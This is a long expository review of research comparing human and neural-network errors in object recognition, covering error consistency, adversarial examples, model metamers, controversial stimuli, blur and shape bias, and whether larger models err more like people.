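That inference needs care, because many of the errors people made at 40 milliseconds must have been unlucky guesses. With two possible answers, someone who recognises 40% of the pictures and guesses the rest will be right about 70% of the time, which is what people scored, and all of their errors will be unlucky guesses. Two people who recognised the same pictures would then have a κ of only about 0.29, and it could not be much higher for a person and a network. Classifiers do not guess, so their agreement with one another has no similar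 limit. Each person also saw only a third of the pictures, so the researchers had to combine three people's answers to make one complete set. The researchers describe people's errors as less predictable than the networks'.

The two halves of the rotated set are stronger evidence, because averaging over many answers removes most of the luck. If hurried people had failed on the same poses as networks, they should have done worse on the half that Noisy Student got wrong, but they did not do significantly worse. People and classifiers also made different mistakes on individual pictures. All five classifiers mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, which few people did even at 40 milliseconds. Hurried viewers had trouble with a jellyfish that resembled a lampshade, but the classifiers got it right.

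## Images built to make people and networks disagree

The most striking evidence for alien errors comes from images that researchers build. The swimming alligator that classifiers labelled a fox squirrel came from a search of existing photographs, but for a researcher with access to a network's internal numbers, building an image is far more efficient. The researcher chooses a goal, such as making the network output "dog", and calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score for "dog". The researcher then adjusts all the pixels to raise that score and repeats the process.

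A successful search proves that such an image exists, but not that anyone is likely to come across one. It can also expose a difference between how people and networks classify images that ordinary photographs don't reveal. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network would do about as well as a person on ordinary photographs. Revealing the difference would require an image such as a lion photographed with a phone.

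Researchers optimise these images against networks and then check whether people react to them too. They cannot optimise images against a person in the same way, because nobody can read out a brain in enough detail. A fair comparison is therefore between people and a second network that was not used in the search.

Error consistency is of little use for these images, because the search for them drives the network's accuracy towards zero. Most studies of them instead test whether people lean towards the network's wrong answer.

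### Adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of an ordinary picture until a network's answer changes, while keeping every colour value within ε levels of the original on a scale from 0 to 255. If ε is small, people still see the same object, perhaps with some faint noise. Such images often cause errors in other networks too, even ones with a different design or different training pictures, so they might also affect people.

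Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people. They built each image to fool ten convolutional networks at once, blurring the networks' input to imitate the eye, and set ε to 32. Viewers saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. There were two important controls:

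- In one, the researchers turned the noise upside down before adding it to the picture. The noise was just as strong but no longer lined up with the object.
- In the other, neither answer was right. Viewers might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog.

When neither answer was right, people chose the targeted category significantly more than half the time. When one was right, they made more errors with the adversarial noise than with the upside-down noise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points.

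They also point out that a change of 32 levels is visible and could cover up important parts of the picture. When 50 people classified cats and dogs with no time limit, they still got 13.5% of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls, so part of the original effect may have come from hidden detail.

Their own experiments used weaker noise and no time limit. In one, about 390 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side. Both might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people were asked which looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking the cleaner image.

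With the noise strength ε at only 2, people chose the version that the networks favoured on 52% of trials. A network that the researchers had not used to build the images chose it on 85.3%. Guessing gives 50%, so people's bias towards that version was about 6% as strong as the network's. People's bias grew with the strength of the noise but averaged only about 6 percentage points above chance over the four strengths tested, which went up to 16. The images that most influenced the independent network also tended to influence people, but the correlation was only 0.18.

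People's choices do lean in the networks' direction, but this appeared only when they were forced to choose between nearly identical pictures. When they classified a single image, they made few errors even at the highest perturbation strength.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Some adversarial images contain no object at all. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet classified as things like "bagel" and "pinwheel". They told people that a machine had labelled each pattern and asked them to guess the label. This directly tests whether people can foresee a machine's errors. Given the network's label and a random one, people picked the network's label 74% of the time.

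In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% agreed with the network "at above-chance rates". Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this figure counts people rather than answers. Anyone who matched the network on two of the 48 patterns counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one. By that standard, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. Of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels in two versions of the experiment, none matched the network on even half of the patterns.

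In the first of their new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and varied the labels offered alongside AlexNet's. AlexNet classified one pattern, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. People did well when the other labels were random, but much worse when they were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit the pattern.

| Choice | Agreement with the network | Chance |
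|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Four labels, three of them random | 50% | 25% |
| Four labels, all plausible | 28.5% | 25% |

People agreed with the networks no more often than chance on images that looked like television static. Choosing patterns that fooled at least nine out of ten networks did not increase agreement. When the alternative answers were plausible, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, although they agreed with one another more than with the networks.

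Zhou and Firestone defend the networks in two ways. First, some adversarial noise is too faint for people to see, so it may fail to affect them because of the limits of their eyesight rather than how they recognise objects. This covers only some cases because, as Dujmović and colleagues reply, other attacks change a picture's colours or the object's pose in ways that anyone can see. Second, a classifier has to choose a label, whereas a person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. This is a good reason not to read too much into a strange label.

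Both papers' results fit the conclusion that people can often rule out labels unrelated to a pattern but usually cannot tell which of several plausible labels the network will give. With 48 options, this makes them about five times as accurate as guessing. Ruling out labels would be most useful where there are few possible answers. For instance, someone who notices odd marks on a speed-limit sign knows that a car's network will probably output a different speed limit.

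### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training can make a network more resistant to attack. During training, engineers create adversarial versions of the training pictures and adjust the network until it gives those the original labels too. Attacks on these networks need larger changes than attacks on ordinary networks, and the changes look different to people.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared a standard ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions. Online volunteers saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Noise built with the standard network hardly affected their answers. At the highest strength, noise built with one of the adversarially trained networks changed about 90% of them. When the researchers designed the noise to make people see a particular animal,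 people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

Gaziv and colleagues describe these changes as small because random noise of the same overall strength does not affect people's answers. But the maximum change, if spread evenly, would shift every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues tested. The gap between people and networks had narrowed a great deal, but people still needed about twice as much noise as a second adversarially trained network to be affected to the same degree.

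A subtler problem is that the network's answer to an altered image may not be wrong. If most people call an altered dog a bird, it is hard to call "bird" a machine error. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found this problem on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their best adversarially trained network was 74% accurate under attack. From a small test of people on images that had fooled it, they estimated that people would be about 90% accurate, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. The fair target for a network on this test is therefore about 90% rather than 100%, which reduces the gap from 26 percentage points to 16.

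Brain data also support this conclusion. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) used scans of regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found that tiny image changes revealed brain-like patterns of sensitivity only in models built on adversarially trained networks.

### Model metamers

Adversarial examples look the same to people but different to a network. Model metamers are the reverse. The name comes from the study of colour, where two physically different lights are metamers if people cannot tell them apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made images that a network treats as equivalent to a natural photograph:

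1. Run the photograph through the network and record the activity at one stage.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Adjust its pixels until it produces almost the same activity at that stage.

In these networks each stage depends only on the one before, so once the activity for two images matches at one stage, it also matches at every later stage, and the network gives both images the same label. If people ignore the same differences between images as the network does, they should recognise the metamer too.

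About 20 people per experiment classified the metamers into the 16 categories used in the laboratory comparisons. They recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the photographs. They recognised fewer from later stages, and were close to guessing at the last stage. This was true for all ten standard networks tested, including five trained on larger collections of images. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier for people to recognise.

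Ordinary tests of error consistency cannot reveal this kind of error, because every image in them contains one of the 16 objects. They don't test whether a network would also classify an image that looks like static as a cat.

Adversarial training made late metamers much easier to recognise, while training with random noise of the same strength did not. People still recognised every tested network's late metamers less often than natural photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so resistance to attack is a poor guide to how human-like a network is in this respect.

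The main objection is that people might have metamers of their own. Each of us might treat some patch of apparent noise as equivalent to a cat, and nobody could find that patch without access to the brain's activity. Feather and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they reply that changes to a network's training and design reduced the problem considerably, which suggests that a recognition system can work without most of these odd equivalences.

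Metamers also provide evidence against the idea that networks share errors with one another that people do not make. Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late metamers, just as people did. The metamers that other networks could recognise were generally the ones people could recognise too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) built metamers that matched several networks at once. Late-stage metamers had usually fooled other networks less than 20% of the time, but some combinations of networks produced late metamers that both people and other networks could recognise. Much of what looks alien in a metamer is therefore specific to one network. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often transfer between networks, and the patterns that fooled nine out of ten networks still meant little to people.

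### Controversial stimuli

A researcher who wants to know which of two networks is more like people can search for images on which the networks disagree. Golan and colleagues call these controversial stimuli. Suppose network A should detect a 7 but not a 3, and network B a 3 but not a 7. An image's score is the smallest of four numbers:

min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability, according to network A, that the image contains a 7. The score is high only if all four conditions hold. If the numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.4, because B assigns a probability of only 0.4 to there being no 7. The search starts from noise and changes the image to raise the score. The researchers used images that scored at least 0.75.

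People then classify the images. Their answers cannot agree with both networks, so they must count against at least one, and nobody has to define the right answer in advance. This avoids the problem of dog images altered so much that they arguably show birds.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The nine models included standard classifiers, adversarially trained ones and generative models, which learn what each digit looks like instead of only how to tell the digits apart. The second experiment tested 60 people and seven models on CIFAR-10.

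Images on which two standard classifiers disagreed usually looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both models. A generative model best predicted people's ratings of digits. For photographs, a hybrid of a generative model and a classifier did best, followed by the adversarially trained networks. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

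The ranking of models changed on ordinary images, where standard classifiers predicted people's ratings of digits better than the generative models did, and a standard classifier was also the best predictor for photographs. This change is the main objection to using controversial stimuli to choose a model for practical work. Golan and colleagues regard the change as a strength for science, because a network with many parameters can match people on familiar images while using the wrong method. However, their tasks were simple, and they tested only one trained network of each kind, so that network's quirks may have affected its rank.

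More recent studies apply similar searches to differences between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) made images near the point where a network's answer switches from one category to another, such as from frog to turtle. Adjusting a model to the answers of people in general raised its accuracy in predicting those answers by about 4%, and adjusting it to individuals added about 2%. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) recruited 40 people to judge pictures that could be a duck or a rabbit, or an elephant or a rabbit. Images like these may have no single human answer for a model to match.

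### From the worst case to ordinary use

The 2018 experiment also tested the adversarial noise turned upside down, so worst-case noise can be compared with other noise of the same strength. On two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to build the images, the adversarial noise succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down noise changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers. Searching for worst-case noise therefore made a changed answer at least 38 times as likely. A network can fail on most adversarial images and still keep the same answer under nearly all accidental noise of equal strength.

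Worst-case tests do not rank models reliably for everyday use either. Across 26 visual models, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how recognisable a model's metamers were and how accurate the model was on the distorted images of the model-vs-human benchmark. That comparison measured accuracy rather than shared errors, but the ranking of models by agreement with people also changed on ordinary digits and photographs. The human experiments from 2018 to 2023 predate today's vision-language models, so they cannot show whether the gaps have since narrowed.

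Networks routinely use the features behind adversarial errors to classify ordinary photographs correctly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, natural photographs well. When the experimenters removed these fragile features from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. On most photographs, the fragile features lead networks to the same answer that people reach using different features.

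How often people and a network disagree in use depends on who chooses the inputs. If nobody is trying to fool the network, only a representative sample of its normal inputs can show how often it disagrees with people. If somebody is, the attacker decides how common the worst case is, and a person checking the picture may notice nothing wrong. The faintest changes are also the easiest to undo. Zhou and Firestone note that a small rotation or change of size is usually enough to restore the network's original answer. An attack on a car's camera would therefore more likely need a visible pattern, which a person might spot.

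## Finding out why the errors differ

To find out why people and a network fail on different images, a researcher has to change one thing, keep everything else the same and compute κ again. A low κ alone does not reveal the cause, and rankings of existing models seldom help, because the models differ in many ways at once. The researcher can change the network's design, its training or the test images. Changing the images takes the least work because the network doesn't have to be retrained, and one such experiment weakened a prominent explanation of why one model's errors looked so human.

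### Imagen as a classifier

Some generative models know what objects look like well enough to make new pictures of them. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, took three programs that make pictures from written descriptions and used them to classify images. Two of the programs, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise. Classification with Imagen works like this:

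1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. Have Imagen remove the noise once for each of the 16 categories, using a description such as "A bad photo of a dog".
3. Measure how far each result is from the original image, pixel by pixel.
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, and choose the category with the smallest average distance.

The right description should help Imagen restore the picture. The distance estimates p(image | dog), which is how likely the image is if it shows a dog. If all 16 categories are equally likely beforehand, the most probable category is the one that makes the image most likely.

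Imagen had not been trained to classify anything, yet its error consistency with people on the model-vs-human benchmark was κ = 0.31, the highest value reported up to then. Its shape bias was 99%, compared with 96% for people. Imagen and the other two programs were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and the other two also struggled to draw a rotated dog on request.

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people see by inferring what could have caused the light reaching their eyes, which would require something like a generative model. If generative training had made Imagen's errors more like people's, that would hint that he was right.

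Jaini and colleagues suspected the noise in particular. Noise hides fine textures before it hides outlines, so a model that learns to work through noise may come to rely on outlines. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with the same kind of noise added. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images as well. They concluded that diffusion-style training was a crucial factor, but left open whether generative training itself, the training data or the language part of the model also contributed. They acknowledged that the three programs took in images of different sizes.

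### The same effect from shrinking the image

Image size matters a great deal. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen receives images of only 64 × 64 pixels, while most classifiers receive 224 × 224. Shrinking a picture to that size removes fine detail, much as blurring does. The researchers then tested a large open-source version of CLIP, which is not generative, on images with detail removed, without changing the network.

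| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shrinking the images was enough to raise CLIP's error consistency with humans (κ) above Imagen's. The best blur was a Gaussian with a width (σ) of 2.5 pixels, which halves the contrast of stripes that repeat about every 13 pixels and almost erases stripes that repeat every 6 pixels. With this blur, CLIP's κ was 0.06 below the human–human level, compared with 0.12 below for Imagen.

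Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy to exactly the human average. A closer match in accuracy can raise κ by itself, but the mismatch factor suggests that this doesn't explain the increase. Calculated from the average accuracies, the factor fell from 1.07 to 1.00 with blurring, so the copied share rose from about 0.26 to 0.37, slightly more than κ did. This is only a rough check, because the benchmark computes κ separately in 46 conditions, and the accuracies may have moved closer together in some of them. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable anyway, since a model that is always right can't share people's errors.

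Several other results support the explanation. Blurring raised κ for almost every model that Wolff and colleagues tested, and it raised CLIP's κ on every type of altered image in the benchmark. Too much blur lowered κ again. The opposite treatment, keeping only fine detail, sharply reduced accuracy and gave low κs.

This shows that removing detail is enough to give an ordinary model errors at least as human-like as Imagen's. It doesn't quite prove that Imagen's score has the same cause, because nobody can give Imagen's basic model a larger image and see whether its κ falls. But the results of Jaini and colleagues include a comparison close to that test. Stable Diffusion took in images of 512 × 512 pixels, and the third program, Parti, took in images of 256 × 256. Both are generative, and their κs were 0.26 and 0.23, no higher than CLIP's. If generative training were the main reason for Imagen's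 human-like errors, these two should have had high κs as well.

Their shape bias did stand out, at 93% and 92%, and small inputs cannot explain that. Generative training may still affect which cues a model uses, though the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Generative classifiers avoid shortcut solutions* (2025) offers other evidence of some difference, citing earlier work in which diffusion models trained only on ImageNet were more accurate on changed images than their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. However, a model can become more accurate on unusual images without sharing more errors with people.

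### What people can see in 200 milliseconds

Blurring a network's images makes its errors more like those of the human volunteers, who saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Wolff and colleagues argue that this happens because much of the fine detail never reached the parts of the volunteers' brains that recognise objects.

Vision scientists use striped patterns to measure what people can see. They reduce the contrast between the stripes until a viewer can no longer detect them. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast the viewer can detect. When people have plenty of time, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. When the pattern is only flashed briefly, their sensitivity shifts towards wider stripes and they miss more of the fine ones, which is roughly what blurring does to a picture.

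Wolff and colleagues used measurements that Donald Kelly published in 1979 to calculate people's sensitivity during a 200-millisecond flash. A flash that starts and stops abruptly contains many rates of flicker, so they combined Kelly's values across those rates. Each image covered 3 degrees of the volunteers' field of view, which let them convert stripe widths into pixels. They then looked for the Gaussian blur closest to the resulting curve, giving coarse patterns more weight because these carry most of the contrast in natural images.

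The closest blur had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest κ. This agreement is good evidence because the calculation used none of the volunteers' answers. Using the sensitivity curve itself as the filter gave a κ of 0.365, practically the same as with the blur. But Kelly's observers looked at moving or flickering stripes, so applying his values to flashed photographs involves some extrapolation.

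To find out whether a different filter would do better, Wolff and colleagues had a computer search for one. The filter could strengthen or weaken each combination of stripe width and direction separately. The computer started with a filter that let everything through and adjusted it to make CLIP right on the images where matching people required a right answer, and wrong on the others. The result was again mostly a blur, with a κ of 0.38. That score is probably slightly too high, because the search adjusted 12,544 numbers using fewer than 12,000 images and kept no images back for testing. Even so, the filter beat the simple blur by only 0.01, so there is probably little more to gain from filtering.

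If this explanation is right, people who look for longer should see more detail, and the best blur should become weaker or disappear. Nobody has tested this, and doing so would be difficult. People with more time move their eyes around the image and make few errors, many of which are lapses of attention or slips of the hand. Shorter flashes would avoid these problems, because people would make plenty of errors to compare and have less time to move their eyes. The best blur should then be stronger for a 100-millisecond flash than for a 200-millisecond one.

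Until someone runs such tests, the blurring result applies only to people who get one quick look. Blurring gives the network one of the volunteers' limits, as Firestone recommended, and this accounts for part of the gap. The result is no reason to expect that blurring would make a network's errors more like those of a radiologist who can study a scan for a minute. Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy by six percentage points, which would be a serious loss in a hospital.

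### What shape bias leaves out

Before blurring, the favourite explanation for unhuman errors was texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", so researchers have tried many ways of making them rely on shape. They measure success on cue-conflict images:

shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

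The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose one network is tested on 1,000 cue-conflict images and gives the shape for 600, the texture for 200 and something else for 200. Its shape bias is 75%. Another network gives the shape for 45, the texture for 5 and something else for 950. Its shape bias is 90%, although it recognised the shape or texture in only 50 images. Wolff and colleagues warn about this problem, which Fenil Doshi and colleagues had described in 2024.

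The results that Jaini and colleagues published show how loosely shape bias and κ are connected:

| | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and test | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per category | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one description per category | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |

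With noise in both training and test, ResNet-50's shape bias almost quadrupled while its κ fell, mostly because of lower accuracy. Adjusting for this with the average accuracies gives a copied share of about 0.25 before and 0.24 after. The network therefore shared about as many errors with people as before, even though it relied far more on shape.

The two CLIP rows are an even cleaner comparison, because the network and images are the same and only the wording of the labels differs. Using one description instead of the average of 80 made CLIP look much more human by shape bias and slightly less human by κ. In the blurring experiments, too, shape bias kept rising as the blur got stronger, long after κ had started to fall.

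A network can also resist misleading textures without using an object's overall shape. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, studied a ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in random styles, one of the most effective ways to raise shape bias. The network still depended heavily on a small detail, the eye, when it recognised an owl.

They then built a test that requires overall shape. Each trial shows a photograph and two scrambled versions that keep its local textures but break up its layout, and the task is to pick the odd one out. People had 800 milliseconds to look and were right 85.5% of the time. For networks, the researchers counted the choice as the image that produced the most different internal activity from the other two. The ordinary ResNet-50 was right 69.4% of the time and the one trained on repainted pictures 52.6%,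 where guessing would give 33%. Training on repainted pictures had made the network respond more like people on cue-conflict images but had also made it less sensitive to layout.

One weakness of this test is that the researchers created the scrambled images by matching the internal activity of another convolutional network, which may make them unusually hard for similar networks to tell from the original. A high score also doesn't prove that a network has human-like vision, since a vision transformer trained to fill in missing parts of pictures scored 93.7%, well above people.

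### Training on blurred images

If blurred test images bring a network's errors closer to people's, blurred training images might too. People see blur all the time, because only the centre of the retina has high resolution and objects nearer or farther than the one in focus look blurred, but training sets contain mostly sharp photographs.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained three versions of each of eight convolutional networks. The first was trained only on sharp pictures. The second used a realistic mixture, based on measurements of people walking around or making sandwiches, in which 69.4% of the pictures were sharp. The third used five levels of blur equally often, from none to a width of 8 pixels. Each network's design and other training settings stayed the same, so any consistent difference between the versions must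 come from the blur.

Strong blur raised shape bias to more than 60%. Blur training also made the networks significantly more accurate on 14 of 19 kinds of distorted image, including several kinds of noise they had never seen, though strong blur did not help with low contrast, fog or snow. On the model-vs-human benchmark, blur training modestly improved κ with people, but Wolff and colleagues note that the κs stayed well below 0.2.

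Blurring CLIP's test images had a much larger effect than blur training, possibly because it removes detail, as a short flash does for people. Blur training teaches a network to cope with missing detail but leaves the detail in sharp test images for it to use. Wolff and colleagues add that a network trained on blurred images also makes fewer errors on them, which could make its pattern of errors less human. But CLIP is also far larger than the networks Jang and Tong trained and learned from many more images, so a fair comparison would require applying both treatments to the same network.

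### Growing up with poor eyesight

Babies start with blurry vision that sharpens over months and years, so the order of the training images might matter as well as the mixture. Jang and Tong report that in their earlier work, networks trained on blurred pictures and then sharp ones soon lost the ability to recognise blurred ones. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* also found little benefit in that order. Mixing the two throughout training worked best, but even then the networks improved only slightly, if at all, at recognising overall shape.

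Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, got a much stronger effect by imitating more of human development. They combined decades of measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision change from birth to age 25. They then trained a network on pictures altered to look as they would to a person of a given age, and raised that age by about two months with each pass through the training set. They tested the network only on sharp images.

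A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34. The version with the strongest developmental changes reached 0.90, within the human range. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the normal network (65% versus 63%).

Lu and colleagues then changed the components one at a time, which makes the study useful for finding causes. Blur alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, and blur with reduced colour raised it to 0.44. Reduced contrast sensitivity alone raised it to 0.73, close to the 0.85 reached with all three together. They argue that strong contrasts in a picture mostly come from the outlines of objects, while faint ones mostly come from textures, so a network with poor contrast sensitivity loses the textures and keeps the outlines. This may be why earlier studies that used only blur found small effects.

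To test whether the order mattered, they gave a network the same range of blur, contrast and colour in random order. Shape bias was clearly lower than with the natural order. This conflicts with the studies in which order did not help, but those studies ordered only blur, and most of the effect here came from contrast. The comparisons of separate ingredients each rest on a single trained network, so small differences, such as 0.41 versus 0.44, mean little.

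The networks also improved on a test that is harder to pass just by ignoring texture. It uses scenes whose parts together form a simple shape, as if a village were arranged to look like a bird. The developmental network named the hidden shape 36% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 14% for one trained on repainted pictures and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of three large vision-language models tested. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also found that infant-like limits on colour, sharpness and timing made networks more resistant to distortions, this time when they learned from unlabelled videos.

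These results are promising for building more robust vision systems, but they are weaker evidence about shared errors, because shape bias, hidden shapes and resistance to distortion all measure what a network gets right. When ResNet-50 was trained and tested with noise, its shape bias rose a great deal but its κ fell.

### Features that the brain lacks

The causes considered so far are outside the network, in its images and training. Comparing its internal activity with a brain's can reveal features that the network has learned to respond to but people may not use. Researchers usually record neurons while a monkey looks at pictures, run the same pictures through a network, and check how well a weighted sum of the network's units predicts each neuron's response. Good networks explain about half of the variation in neurons' responses in the inferior temporal cortex, the area at the end of the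 brain's pathway for recognising objects. Researchers often call such networks "brain-like".

A network can pass this test with features that the brain doesn't have. Suppose a group of neurons responds only to an animal's outline and size, and a network also responds to the grain of the animal's fur. The network's responses can predict every neuron perfectly if grain gets a weight of zero. But the neurons' responses cannot predict the network's response to grain, and if the network relies on grain to choose a label, it will make errors that the brain would not.

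In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) therefore also tried to predict network units from neurons. Networks that predicted neurons well often had many units that the neurons could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions. The study used 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, and another 300 in other styles, such as outlines and drawings, according to *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), York University's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

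Electrodes reach only a tiny part of the brain, so the missing features might exist in neurons that nobody recorded. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier presentation of the work, reports 288 recording sites in two macaques. The comparison between monkeys partly answers this objection, because equally limited recordings were enough to predict another monkey's neurons in both directions. Some features of the network may still exist elsewhere in the brain, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

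Muzellec and Kar compared the tenth of a network's units that the neurons predicted best with the tenth they predicted worst. The best-predicted units were better at predicting how well 80 people and the monkeys could tell the objects apart. This held across object categories. It fits the idea that the features a network shares with the brain produce its human-like errors and its other features produce the rest.

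In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault suggests that the extra features might be fragile ones that work on familiar pictures but not on unfamiliar ones. He proposes that networks pick up many such features because they have fewer constraints than brains. In support, he points to Muzellec and Kar's finding that neurons predict adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones. The altered images and metamers of adversarially trained networks also make more sense to people.

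This evidence is still a correlation. A direct test would switch off only the units whose activity cannot be predicted from brain activity, then recompute κ between the network and people. If those units cause the errors that people don't make, κ, adjusted for any change in accuracy, should rise more than it does when the same number of randomly chosen units are switched off.

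## Whether larger and newer models err more like people

The experiments on causes changed one property of a network at a time. Companies that build vision models change many at once, mostly toward more training images, larger networks and higher accuracy. If networks fail on different images from people because the networks are too small or were trained on too few images, the difference should shrink as models improve, even if no one is trying to reduce it. But it could grow if better models succeed by using information that people do not use.

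Models are converging on people only if κ with people rises with model size or date on the same images, rises by more than closer accuracy alone would produce, and gets nearer to the human–human level. That level is 0.43 on the model-vs-human benchmark, so a rise from 0.15 to 0.20 would leave most of the gap. The copied share, which allows for a mismatch in accuracy, gives a rough check on the second condition.

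### The 52 models of 2021

The model-vs-human benchmark was the first large test of this kind. Geirhos and colleagues chose its 52 models to differ in design, training method and number of training images, from about a million to 940 million. The models' error consistency with people (κ) ranged from 0.138 to 0.281.

Adding layers did not raise κ with people. ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 share a basic design and the same training images, and the number in each name is its number of layers. Accuracy on the altered images rose with each increase in layers, from 0.52 to 0.58, while κ with people was 0.201, 0.205, 0.208, 0.192 and 0.190. The 2020 study also found no general tendency for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy to agree more with people.

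More training images seemed to make models' errors more like people's. The 12 models trained on more than ImageNet had an average κ of 0.226, against 0.190 for the other 40. Geirhos and colleagues fitted a regression model to all 52 and found a highly significant effect of large datasets and a weaker effect of using transformers rather than convolutional networks. But the difference of 0.036 is small, about 15% of the gap between 0.190 and the human–human level. Two ordinary ResNet-50s, trained on the same images by different teams, differed by almost as much (0.208 and 0.178).

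Accuracy closer to people's also explains most of it. The 12 models averaged 0.70 on the altered images and the other 40 averaged 0.55, while people averaged 0.72. Correcting for accuracy gives both groups a copied share of about 0.23. The correction uses average accuracies, so it could be off by a few hundredths, but it leaves little sign that data-rich models as a group had started to make mistakes on the same images as people.

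The table shows individual models' results after the same correction. The last model is ViT-22B, a vision transformer that Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues described in 2023, with 22 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Wolff and colleagues list its scores on the benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people | Copied share (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
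| ResNet-152 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 (14 million images) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Noisy Student (300 million images) | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| CLIP (400 million images) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| People | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

ViT-22B is very large and very accurate, yet its κ is lower than that of CLIP, a much smaller model from 2021. ViT-22B's copied share is only slightly higher than that of AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Greater size clearly improved accuracy on altered images, but it did little to increase the overlap between the images that are hard for the model and those that are hard for people.

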